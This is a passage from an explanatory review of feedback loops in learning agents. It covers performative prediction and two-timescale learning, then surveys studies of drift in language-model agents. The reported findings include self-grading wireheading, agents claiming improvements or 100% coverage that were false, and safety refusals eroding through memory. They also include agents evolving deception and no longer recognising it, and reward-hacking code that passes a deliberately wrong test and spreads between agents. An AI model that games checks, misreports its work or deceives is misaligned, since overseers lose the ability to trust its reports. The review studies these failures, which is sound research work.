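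A stricter evaluator can raise the gain. If an incident scores −6 instead of −4, each point of bias adds 0.07 to the corridor's apparent value, so k rises to 0.7 and the bias settles at 5 points instead of 3. At a score of −9, k reaches 1 and the bias no longer settles.

A designer can slow the loop with a learning rate, η, so that each round moves the forecast only part of the way:

next bias = (1 − η) × present bias + η × (a + k × present bias).

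Each round now multiplies the distance from the balance point by 1 − η(1 − k). With k = −1.2, slower learning fixes the overcorrection. At η = 0.5 the multiplier is −0.1, so the swings die out almost at once and the bias settles at about 0.7 points. With k = 1.2 the multiplier is above 1 for every positive learning rate, so slower learning only delays the runaway. At η = 0.1 the distance still doubles about every 35 rounds.

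### When retraining converges

Predictions can also feed back through the world itself. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and work out when repeated retraining settles. Let θ be the model's parameters, D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using that model, and ℓ(z; θ) its loss on an observation z. Each round selects the model that best fits the data its predecessor produced:

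θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ_t)}[ℓ(z; θ)].

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the data's sensitivity to the model. If the parameters change by one unit, the data distribution shifts by at most ε, counting both how much probability moves and how far. The strong convexity, γ, measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and so how strongly the data determine the best model. The smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. A shift in the data therefore cannot move the next model far if β is small and γ is large. The proof shows that retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, so εβ/γ is an upper limit on the size of the loop gain.

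Suppose the robot's model is just its forecast and its loss is squared error. Then γ and β both equal 2, and the condition is ε < 1. If each one-point rise in the forecast makes the robot drive more slowly, cutting incidents by half a point, ε is 0.5 and retraining converges.

Perdomo and colleagues give examples in which retraining never settles because one of the condition's assumptions fails. With a linear loss, which has no curvature, the model can jump between two extremes forever, however weak the feedback. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that γ/β is also the exact threshold for learning by gradient descent, which takes small steps instead of refitting the whole model.

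An evaluator can break the condition by turning a smooth forecast into a sudden choice of route. Suppose the robot uses the corridor only when the forecast chance of people in its path is below 8%. Nurses come out to meet the robot when it does, so a camera records people there 10% of the time. When the robot takes the slow route, the corridor is quieter and the camera records 5%. A forecast of 5% sends the robot into the corridor, the new data raise the forecast to 10%, and the robot switches to the slow route until the forecast falls back to 5%. No forecast is stable, because every forecast below the cutoff produces data above it, and vice versa. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point to a real threshold of this kind in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. Schools in Wisconsin help students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and actual graduation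 rates jump at that cutoff.

### What later work relaxed

Farina and Perdomo drop every assumption about how the data respond. They consider "no-regret" learners, whose average loss over time approaches or beats that of the best single model in hindsight. If the agent picks at random among all the models such a learner has produced, the mixture is approximately stable and becomes more so over time. But above the old threshold, finding a single stable model without randomising is PPAD-complete, which computer scientists take as strong evidence that no efficient method exists.

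If the robot learned in small steps, for example, its forecast would hover around 8%. It would enter the corridor on about 60% of days, and the camera's average would be 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 5% = 8%, matching the forecast. Yet on the days it enters, the risk is 10%, and the robot loses 0.1 a trip compared with the slow route. It needs one forecast for when it enters and another for when it stays away. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest that the bank could predict default separately for each interest rate. They add that separate predictions would not stop customers from changing their finances to suit the model.

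Neural networks need a different relaxation because their losses are not convex in their parameters. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) assume that the data respond to the model's predictions, not its parameters. This is realistic for the robot because two networks that make the same forecasts send it the same way. The loss then has to be strongly convex only in the predictions, as squared error is. In exchange, they need a stricter limit on how the data can shift, and no model may produce observations that are impossible under another. If the functions the network can represent do not form a convex set, they guarantee convergence only to a small neighbourhood of a stable model.

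Using older data can help too. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves convergence for a wider range of problems when the learner trains on the last two rounds of data instead of only the latest. In the robot's equation, averaging the last two biases makes the swings at k = −1.2 die away, but the bias at k = 1.2 still grows without limit.

The original theory also assumes that the data depend only on the current model. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) adopts a version in which tomorrow's data also depend on today's. A patient whom the robot has startled might avoid the corridor for weeks, whatever the robot now forecasts. Farina and Perdomo extend their guarantee for mixtures to this case.

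A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest possible loss. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that responds to forecasts about it. Suppose when a model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable forecast is 75%, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 83%, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, because an exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that stable models can be far from the lowest loss, and they develop methods for finding models that achieve it. For a world model, though, the 75% forecast has the advantage of matching the coin's actual probability, whereas training for the lowest loss would reward the model for influencing the outcome.

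### Why one learner should look still to the other

The relative speed of the two learners also matters. Let m be the world model's error and e the evaluator's, and suppose that at each step

m changes by r × (e − m), and
e changes by s × (2e − 4m).

The world model gradually copies the evaluator's error, e, into its own error, m. The term 2e makes the evaluator's error grow, while the term −4m counteracts that growth. Once the world model has caught up, m equals e, and the evaluator's error shrinks by 2s × e per step, where s is the evaluator's rate. If both rates are 0.1, the correction arrives too late, and the errors spiral outwards by about 6% a step. If the evaluator's rate is only 0.01, the errors shrink by about 4% a step.

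*Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales* (Borkar, 2024) explains how coupled learners can settle when one learns much more slowly than the other. The slow learner stays almost still while the fast one updates, so the fast learner can settle as if its target were fixed. The slow learner can then respond to output that has effectively settled already. The classic proof requires the slow learner's step size to become negligible compared with the fast learner's. Both learners must also stay within bounds, and each must have a single stable resting point.

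Many proofs assumed that the learners stay bounded. Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove it in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, even when each observation depends on the one before, as a robot's observations do. Their proof shows that the fast learner's size can never greatly exceed the largest size the slow learner has reached so far.

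The best-known use is in actor-critic methods, where a critic estimates values and an actor adjusts the policy to improve them. In *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Konda and Tsitsiklis make the actor learn more slowly than the critic, because the critic has to estimate the value of the actor's current policy. If the policy changed too quickly, the critic's estimates would always be for an old one.

The actor can sometimes learn faster than the critic. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin, 2022) proves that this arrangement also converges when the agent stores a separate value for every state. In the paper's experiments, it performed about as well as the usual arrangement of a fast critic and a slow actor. The paper describes the slow learner as the leader in a game and the fast one as the follower, which reacts to each of the leader's moves.

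Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to a world model and a policy. The policy maximises reward inside the model, and the model fits the data the policy collects. Learning was inefficient when both took small steps at once. It could become unstable when each moved straight to its best response, because a large change of policy takes the agent to places where the model is inaccurate. Their algorithms let one learner adapt quickly while the other changes cautiously, and they matched or beat earlier methods with less data. Zheng, Fiez and colleagues (2021), in *Stackelberg Actor-Critic*, report that cycling between actor and critic also decreases when one of them, the leader, accounts for how the other will respond.

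These results suggest that an ethical layer should learn more slowly than the world model it judges. Suppose nightly retraining halves the remaining error in the robot's forecast. After a week, less than 1% of the original error is left, so an ethical layer that revises its limits weekly would respond to a nearly settled forecast. If it revised them nightly, it would respond to a forecast that was still changing, partly because of its own last revision. The layer can still veto a dangerous plan immediately, since only its learning has to be slow. Wang and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for language-model agents, with a fast loop that keeps the agent to its current goal and a slow loop that revises the goal when violations persist.

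However, a slow layer also takes longer to correct its own mistakes, and the world model adapts to those mistakes in the meantime. The theorems describe the limit as the ratio of speeds approaches zero, so they do not establish that weekly updates are slow enough for a particular hospital.

### When the evaluator falls behind

A critic can also learn too slowly. Modhe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) found this problem in *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* when they trained world models with value-aware losses, which count errors by their effect on estimated value. In a common design, the agent updates its world model many times on real experience, then trains its policy and critic on experience that the model generates. The critic stays fixed during the model updates, so its values become increasingly outdated. For example, the robot's critic might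 still rate the turn into the corridor at 0.75 after the forecast had risen from 5% to 10% and the turn's value had fallen to 0.5. Further updates would then weigh the model's errors by the wrong values.

Modhe and colleagues refitted the critic between model updates while holding the policy fixed, every 20 updates in one existing algorithm and every 5 in another. This required no extra real experience. In the first algorithm, value-aware training without the refits usually did no better than training the model to predict the next state. With the refits, performance improved in every environment except two of the easiest. The second algorithm still performed very poorly with value-aware losses on simulated "ant" and "half cheetah" robots, so stale values were not the only problem.

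This is consistent with the case for a slow ethical layer. A critic estimates the consequences of the current model and scores, so it has to update as they change. An ethical layer determines what the scores or limits should be, and the other learners need those to stay stable.

### How a critic can diverge by itself

A critic that learns by bootstrapping, training one estimate towards a target that contains another, has a feedback loop of its own. Suppose the robot's critic has a single adjustable number, w, and estimates the value of the turn into the corridor as w and that of the corridor itself as 2w. Both true values are zero. The critic discounts the next state's value by 10%, so its target for the turn is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. If w is positive, each update raises it towards the target but also raises the corridor's estimated value, which moves the target further away. With a learning rate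 of 0.1, w grows by 8% per update. A smaller learning rate would only delay the divergence, because the loop gain is 1.8.

Two things normally prevent this growth. If the critic stored a separate number for each place, raising the turn's value would not change the corridor's. And if the robot regularly finished trips through the corridor, it would learn that nothing of value followed. Each update from those trips would multiply w by 0.6, more than cancelling the growth. An ethical layer that vetoed the corridor would end those trips, and if the critic kept training on imagined steps into the corridor, nothing would stop w from growing.

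The risk of divergence therefore comes from combining bootstrapping, shared parameters, and data that do not match the behaviour the critic is evaluating. Konda and Tsitsiklis write that methods relying on a critic alone converge only "in rather limited settings". Designers can change the update rule to avoid divergence. Mahadevan and colleagues prove convergence for one such rule, temporal-difference learning with gradient correction, when the agent learns about one policy from data generated by another. Their proof covers critics whose estimates are linear in their parameters, which excludes deep networks.

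### Settling in the wrong place

A loop can be stable and still produce a wrong forecast, such as the robot's 7%. Rajeswaran and colleagues point out that their game between model and policy can have several equilibria. A robot that has stopped using a safe corridor after early bad luck may be at one of them. Its model is accurate wherever it still goes, and its policy is the best one according to that model, so nothing pushes either learner to change.

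A world model that predicts its own codes can settle on a bad solution in which every situation gets the same code. LeCun's design prevents this collapse with extra terms in the loss. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) shows that the speeds of the learners can also prevent it. In its analysis, the predictor adapts fully before each small step of the encoder, and the encoder receives no gradient through the code it is trying to predict. Under these conditions, codes that start out different cannot become identical. In tests on 100 small random environments, removing either condition made the codes begin to collapse.

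### Drift along directions that nothing corrects

Instability amplifies errors. Drift needs no amplification, only small changes that nothing reverses. Suppose each update shifts the robot's score for an incident by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01. Random changes partly cancel, so their spread grows with the square root of their number. After 10,000 updates it is

0.01 × √10,000 = 1.0.

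A score that began at −4 could now easily be −3 or −5, although no single update was large enough to notice.

Now suppose that each update also pulls the score 1% of the way back to an anchor at −4. The spread levels off at

0.01 / √(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.07,

and stays there however long training continues. The difference is greater if the updates also lean slightly in one direction. An average push of 0.001 per update would move an unanchored score by 10 points over the same period, but an anchored one by only 0.1. The anchor has to be right, of course, because a score tied to a mistaken value will settle near the mistake.

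Coupled learners can drift without changing the training signal. Many pairs of forecast and incident score give the corridor the same value, so a robot that learned only from that value could drift from one pair to another without its loss rising. Tying the forecast to a camera's count would prevent this drift, since the forecast could no longer change to offset changes in the score.

Engineers can tell instability from drift by perturbing the system slightly. Suppose they lower a robot's forecast by one point, retrain it, and compare it with an identical robot that they left alone. If the gap shrinks to half a point, the loop gain is about 0.5. If it grows to 1.2 points, the loop is unstable. If it stays at one point, nothing is correcting errors in that direction, and small changes will accumulate. An effect that lasts after the perturbation ends is a form of hysteresis, which researchers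 can also test for in language-model agents. If the gap vanishes, the loop returns to its resting point, but engineers need outside evidence to check whether that point is right.

### Where the guarantees fail

Deep networks violate several of the conditions behind these theorems. Their losses are not strongly convex in the parameters, so Perdomo and colleagues' original result does not apply, and the version by Mofakhami and colleagues may guarantee convergence only to a neighbourhood of a stable point. Farina and Perdomo's rates for their mixtures rely on convex losses, and Konda and Tsitsiklis's proof requires a linear critic.

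Deep networks can also have many resting points. Borkar studies how much of the two-timescale argument still holds in that case. The slow learner still follows an average of the fast learner's behaviour, but there may be several such averages, and the theory does not determine which one applies. He proves that the slow learner eventually stays close to a certain kind of set, within which it may keep moving. A designer who applied this result to an ethical layer would not know where the layer would end up, or whether it would stop changing.

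A changing world causes a separate problem, because the classic proofs use step sizes that shrink towards zero. Shrinking steps let random noise average out, but a learner with tiny steps can hardly respond to anything new. Suppose the robot's forecast is the average of 1,000 trips at a 10% incident rate, and building work then raises the rate to 20%. After another 100 trips, the average has reached only 10.9%. A forecast that always moves 1% of the way towards the latest outcome would have reached about 16%, but it would never stop fluctuating. Even if the rate stayed at 10%, it would have a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so on some mornings it would fall below 8% by chance and the robot would take the corridor.

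## Drift in language-model agents that learn from their own evaluations

Language-model agents run a closed loop largely in text. The model acts, for example by editing code or answering a customer, and a judge scores the result. The judge may be the same model, another model, an automatic test or a customer who leaves a rating. The agent draws a lesson from the score, stores it, and reads it alongside its instructions on the next task. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write the update as

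θ′ = f(θ, τ, r),

where θ is everything about the agent that can change (the model's weights, its memory, its tools and its workflow), τ is the sequence of things it did, and r is the feedback.

A language-model agent that learns from its own evaluations usually has no separate world model, so a stored lesson such as "customers like refunds" becomes part of its picture of the world. An evaluation that changes the agent's memory or weights is therefore downward feedback.

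Suppose the hospital robot plans with a language model that reads notes from earlier trips. The robot keeps a note of every trip the judge scores as a success but of only one incident in five, because the judge labels the rest as unusual. After 100 trips down the first corridor, 10 of which had incidents, it has 90 notes of clear trips and two of incidents. Although every note is true, a forecast based on them puts the chance of an incident at 2/92, or 2.2%, so the robot values the corridor at 0.89 instead of 0.5.

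To find the cause, an engineer could first replace the notes with the full log of 100 trips. If the forecast returns to 10%, the fault was only in the record the robot consulted. If someone had also fine-tuned the model on the notes, the forecast might stay low, which would mean that the robot's belief had changed in a way that editing the notes could not undo. The engineer could then tell the robot that people step out on 10% of trips. If it used that figure and still took the corridor, its values would have changed. Most experiments on drift measure only behaviour, so readers have to infer from their designs which of these happened.

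### What people can inspect and undo

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides a long-running agent into five layers:

| Layer | What people can see | What they can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | only its effects on behaviour | evaluate from outside |
| Alignment training | only its effects on behaviour | run safety evaluations |
| Self-description (a text file the agent may edit) | all of it | compare versions, approve, restore |
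| Memory | its contents, but not how strongly they influence the agent | inspect contents, review what the agent chooses to store |
| Weight changes after deployment | almost nothing directly | save checkpoints, test behaviour, require approval |

Tallam compares the layers by multiplying how often each one changes, how strongly it affects the others and how hard it is to reverse, then dividing by how easy it is to observe. With illustrative values, the self-description scores 0.02, memory 0.61 and weight changes 0.90. The self-description changes most often, but people can read it and restore it. The low reversibility that Tallam assigns to weights is debatable, since an operator who has saved a checkpoint can restore it exactly, though the agent then loses anything useful it has learned since.

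Tallam then tested whether restoring the readable layer is enough. The agent, built on GPT-4.1-mini, began with a self-description that emphasised careful reasoning and openness about uncertainty. Tallam replaced it with one that called for concise, decisive answers with few caveats. The agent then interacted repeatedly with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it chose which interactions to remember. Finally, Tallam restored the original self-description but left the memory in place. GPT-4.1 judged the agent's answers to five ambiguous tasks, such as how to handle a suspicious payment.

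The score for the decisive trait was 2.0 at baseline, 7.0 after the edit and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the shift that survived was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

The weights never changed, so the surviving shift depended on the memory, and deleting it would have returned the model to its original input. The agent's values may not have changed either. Its memory contained evidence that its users preferred quick, confident answers, which was true of the users it had interacted with. No comparison group built up the same memories under the original self-description, so the users' preferences alone might have produced much of the 5.4. The experiment also used only five tasks and one model family.

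A second pilot used two model families and ten tasks, and measured how far the answers had moved from the baseline answers instead of asking a judge. The ratios for difference in meaning were 0.78 and 0.80. But the memory in this pilot was a fixed set of 50 prewritten, unrelated technical questions and answers, so it is hard to see how it could have preserved the edit. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot cannot separate a lasting effect of memory from the general effect of adding text to the context.

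### Agents that grade themselves

The quality of an agent's memory depends on the judgments that decide what enters it, and the easiest judge to use is the agent itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tested what happens when a model's own grade becomes its reward, a simple form of reward tampering. Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on film-review classification, single-digit arithmetic or one-sentence news summaries. One group was rewarded according to an outside score. A second group also graded its own answers, but those grades did not affect its reward. In the third group, the self-grade was the reward.

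Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, it reached about 0.92 when the self-grade was the reward and 0.55 when the self-grade was ignored. Both groups used the same prompts, so the 0.37 difference is due to the reward. Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 in the group rewarded with the outside score. On film reviews, where answers are clearly right or wrong, inflation was only about 0.20.

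The 0.55 is harder to interpret as overconfidence because ROUGE, the accuracy measure for summaries, counts overlap with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can therefore score poorly, and a model that gave it a reasonable 0.7 would appear overconfident.

Training changed the weights in this experiment, but the models may not have come to believe that their summaries were excellent. A grade of 1 earned full reward regardless of the summary's quality, so a model could learn to write "1" without believing the summary deserved it. A test for changed belief would be to ask the trained model to compare its summaries with better ones when its answer doesn't affect its reward. Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to inflate its grades and still do the task. Larger models might inflate their grades less, or do so in ways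 that are harder to detect.

A better evaluator helps only if it can observe the outcome that matters. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an agent edited a website to increase sign-ups. A simulator the agent could not access calculated how many people would sign up after each change. Only the evaluator, which decided whether to keep each change, varied between versions. Each version ran three times for six cycles, starting from 33.3 sign-ups.

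| Evaluator | Accepted changes that did not help | Unhelpful changes it accepted | Helpful changes it rejected | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 56% | 100% | 0% | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files and changes | 44% | 40% | 37.5% | 86.7 |
| The simulator's count | 0% (by definition) | 0% | 0% | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle. When its own claim decided whether a change was kept, sign-ups reached an average peak of 95.0, then fell to 76.7 as the site accumulated plausible changes that made it worse. The stronger model approved a new banner and list of benefits that reduced sign-ups by 23 because they made the page heavier. On a second task, the stronger model could tell from the files whether the site met the requirements and made no such mistakes, so its trouble on the first task was missing information. Even on the second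 task, half the changes accepted on the agent's own claim did not help. When the simulator returned only "accepted" or "rejected", the final average was 110.0, so numbers in the feedback mattered little.

No one retrained the agent, and there is no evidence in the results that its aims changed. It was already wrong about which edits would help. The loop added a record of approved "improvements" and a worse website as the starting point for the next cycle. Park and Choi describe an earlier real deployment in which an agent approved all 57 cycles it evaluated while the business measures stayed flat or at zero.

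Park and Choi's controlled study is a small pilot, and its simulator responded to only four features of the site. The simulator also counted removing email verification as an improvement, although this might only admit fake accounts. Park and Choi broadened their definition of a false improvement after first drafting it. The original definition covered only changes with exactly zero effect, and all three evaluators would have scored 0% under it.

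An agent can also judge each item correctly while misjudging how many there are. *Forage V2* (Xie, 2026) recalls a result from the first version of Forage, a system that collects data from open-ended sources. A single agent working without an independent evaluator reported 100% coverage when it had found only 15.9% of the items. It falsely believed that the items it had found were all that existed, and its self-evaluation could not expose the error because it took the total from the same search. With a separate evaluator that estimated the total from outside sources, the system found 98.8%.

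In the second version, the evaluator and the agent that plans the search each write lessons after a run. They store the lessons as readable files, add new versions without overwriting old ones, and treat them as advice. Over six runs of collecting data on Nvidia graphics cards, the number of entries grew from 0 to 54. When a weaker model started with a stronger model's notes, its average coverage rose from 93.1% to 98.6% and the average number of rounds it needed fell from 7.0 to 4.5.

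Three of the runs with inherited notes also arrived at the same total, 266 products. Xie suggests that the notes calibrated the evaluation. But runs that begin with the same notes can also inherit the same mistake, and their agreement doesn't show which of the two happened. Because the lessons are stored in files and not in the weights, an operator could remove a suspect lesson and run the search again.

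### Safety behaviour that fades with experience

Shao and colleagues use the term "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself, and they looked for it in all four components that can change. In one memory experiment, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and distilled strategies from them. Once it had these strategies, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

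The researchers then told the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide independently. Refusals rose to 66.9%, so part of the problem was how the agent used its memories. The weights never changed, and removing the memories would have restored the original behaviour.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found a similar effect in a simulated household. Although the agents stored experiences only from harmless tasks, attacks on them soon succeeded much more often, and no model returned to its original level of safety. Safety continued to decline in runs of more than 800 steps, as the agents added to their memory with no fixed reference to correct the drift.

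Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. It behaved safely until about round 50, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. The agent may well have forecast customers' behaviour accurately. The fault lay in using ratings to represent the interests of the business, so a better forecast would not have solved the problem.

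In 40 hand-built cases, leading models with a memory of past successes often repeated what had scored well even when it harmed the user or the business. One medical agent offered a gunshot victim reassurance and suggested deep breaths. Without the memory, the models did nothing unsafe in these cases. Telling the models to treat memories as reference material reduced the average rate of unsafe behaviour from 71.8% to 51.4%.

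Changes to the weights are harder to reverse. Models that trained on coding tasks they had set themselves became gradually less safe over 200 steps, even though the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its rate before the self-training. Another agent, which had trained itself to use a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and became less cautious about phishing sites. It seems to have stopped refusing because it gave less priority to avoiding harm, but it may have become less cautious because it no longer recognised the danger. The tests recorded only what the agent did, so they can't confirm these explanations.

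Drift also depends on the kind of training. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measured 15 aspects of alignment before and after models learned new tasks. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, caused the largest and fastest changes. Reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards caused smaller changes. Penalising departures from the original model reduced the drift from fine-tuning but did not eliminate it.

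A workflow can become less safe while the model, including its values and beliefs, stays the same. When Shao and colleagues used an optimiser to improve a coding agent's workflow, the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow produced three answers and combined them, tending to favour the most detailed one, which was sometimes the most harmful.

### Learning the wrong lesson from easy problems

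Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, show how a history of accurate feedback can lead an agent astray. Their agents solved mathematics problems either by reasoning directly, at a cost of 0.2, or with a coding tool, at a cost of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. The tool is therefore worth its extra cost on an easy problem only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than

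0.5 / 1.2 = 42 percentage points.

An increase of 10 points is enough on a hard problem. Before each test on hard problems, the agents worked through some easy ones, and their prompts included a record of what they had done and earned. Two versions of Qwen3-4B had first been trained to favor using the tool, one by comparing good and bad responses (DPO) and the other by direct reward (GRPO).

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, start → round 5 | Accuracy on hard problems, start → round 5 |
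|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |

Both trained versions started out more accurate than the ordinary one and ended up less accurate. Han and colleagues describe this as alignment giving way to immediate feedback. Another explanation is that the agents generalized too broadly from biased experience. They learned correctly from their history that they could solve easy problems without the tool, but they applied that lesson to hard problems too. They may have cared just as much about correct answers as before, and the lesson existed only in the prompt.

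A second experiment placed eight agents in a game where they could collude. If enough agents joined in, each colluder's capital grew by 20%, and otherwise it shrank by 20%. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. Colluding was therefore profitable on average if the chance of success was above one half. Over three rounds, early successes encouraged more agents to join when two or four colluders were enough, and early failures discouraged them when six or eight were needed. Changes in the agents' forecasts of one another could explain this response, even if they wanted the money as much as before. But some agents had been trained to avoid collusion, and their aversion weakened once they saw that it was profitable.

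### Goals inherited from another agent

In 2025, *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that every agent it tested drifted from its assigned goal to some degree during long tasks, in contexts of up to more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The evidence pointed to growing imitation of patterns in the agent's own history. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models in the same stock-trading simulation. The agents had to maximise profit while messages from stakeholders urged them to reduce emissions, or the other way round. The researchers measured drift as

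0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that suit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget.

An agent that put 70% of its budget into suitable stocks and 30% into unsuitable ones would score 0.3. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the newer models stayed at or near zero.

Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over a simulation in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Some others, including the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually identified the right goal but had difficulty returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the settings. In a version where the goal changed partway through, several models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited.

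This is weak evidence that the models' values changed, because many could still state the right goal. Some had also misunderstood the task. GPT-5-mini recovered completely once its instructions made clear that it should use the entire budget, including money already invested. In another test, the researchers replaced the goal in the instructions after 15 steps, and Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old one. They may have chosen to continue or failed to notice the change. How willing a model was to put its main instructions above a user's did not reliably predict how well it resisted drift.

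Each stock-trading test had only ten runs, and the results varied considerably between runs. Early tests in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect of an inherited history depends heavily on the setting. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Agents that stop recognising their own deception

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that rewrite their own instructions to win. In 50 scenarios, two agents competed for a contract. Each had a private profile of its real abilities. A client model chose the winner from the agents' public claims, and GPT-4o, which could see the profiles, identified deceptive statements. After one session, an agent reflected on what had happened and revised its written strategy, with no change to its weights.

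When GPT-5 was told neither to deceive nor to avoid deceiving, its win rate rose from 6% to 48% after the revision, and the share of its turns that contained deception rose from 64% to 78%. Deception was already common before the revision, as agents across six models had said something false in at least 84% of single-turn sessions.

The researchers also told some agents to evolve towards honesty and others towards deception, then asked them to identify their own deceptive statements. Agents in the honest and unguided groups identified all of them. Among those guided towards deception, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 67% and Qwen3-Max 70%. These agents never labelled an honest statement as deceptive, so they had not simply become careless.

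Ying and colleagues interpret this as rationalisation and self-deception, in which agents come to regard a lie as a "strategic necessity". The agents might have been wrong about their abilities. Alternatively, they might have known the facts but stopped counting some lies as deception, or been unwilling to admit to them. Asking an agent a plain factual question, such as whether it could finish the work in six weeks, would help distinguish these explanations. If it answered correctly from its profile, its world model would be intact and the change would be in how it classified or reported its conduct.

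The honesty results are also puzzling. Deception appeared in only about 40% of the honesty-guided agents' turns, but for Gemini and Kimi K2, deceptive claims per session rose from about 3.7 without guidance to between 5.3 and 5.4 with it. Ying and colleagues attribute the increase to more intense rhetoric, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. If the count is right, the guidance may have concentrated the deception in fewer turns without making the agents honest. The auditor was a language model, but its judgements agreed closely with those of human annotators.

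### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

When several agents share a record, one agent's verdict can shape what all the others expect to work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The rules forbade writing code to suit particular tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

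Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the file was empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a statement that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

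Rejecting a cheat did little to stop agents that later saw it from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) cheated. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

Vaid offers two explanations. The first is that an accepted cheat may act as permission, and agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. The second is that the cheat supplies a method, because it shows working code that passes a test no honest solution can pass. Labeling the cheat "rejected" withdraws the permission but leaves the code visible. Measurements inside Llama-3.1-8B give the first explanation some support. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant explicit permission to cheat, agents that saw an accepted cheat averaged 0.49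 and those that saw it without labels averaged 0.35, although the margins of error overlapped.

The weights were fixed, so any change had to come from the text that the agents read. To test whether the change lasted, Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had first seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect disappeared when the conversation ended. An accepted cheat seems to have changed what agents believed was allowed or would work in that setting, and there is little sign of a lasting change in values. Whether training on such records would make the change last is unknown.

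Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabelled work from six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second problem, though, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

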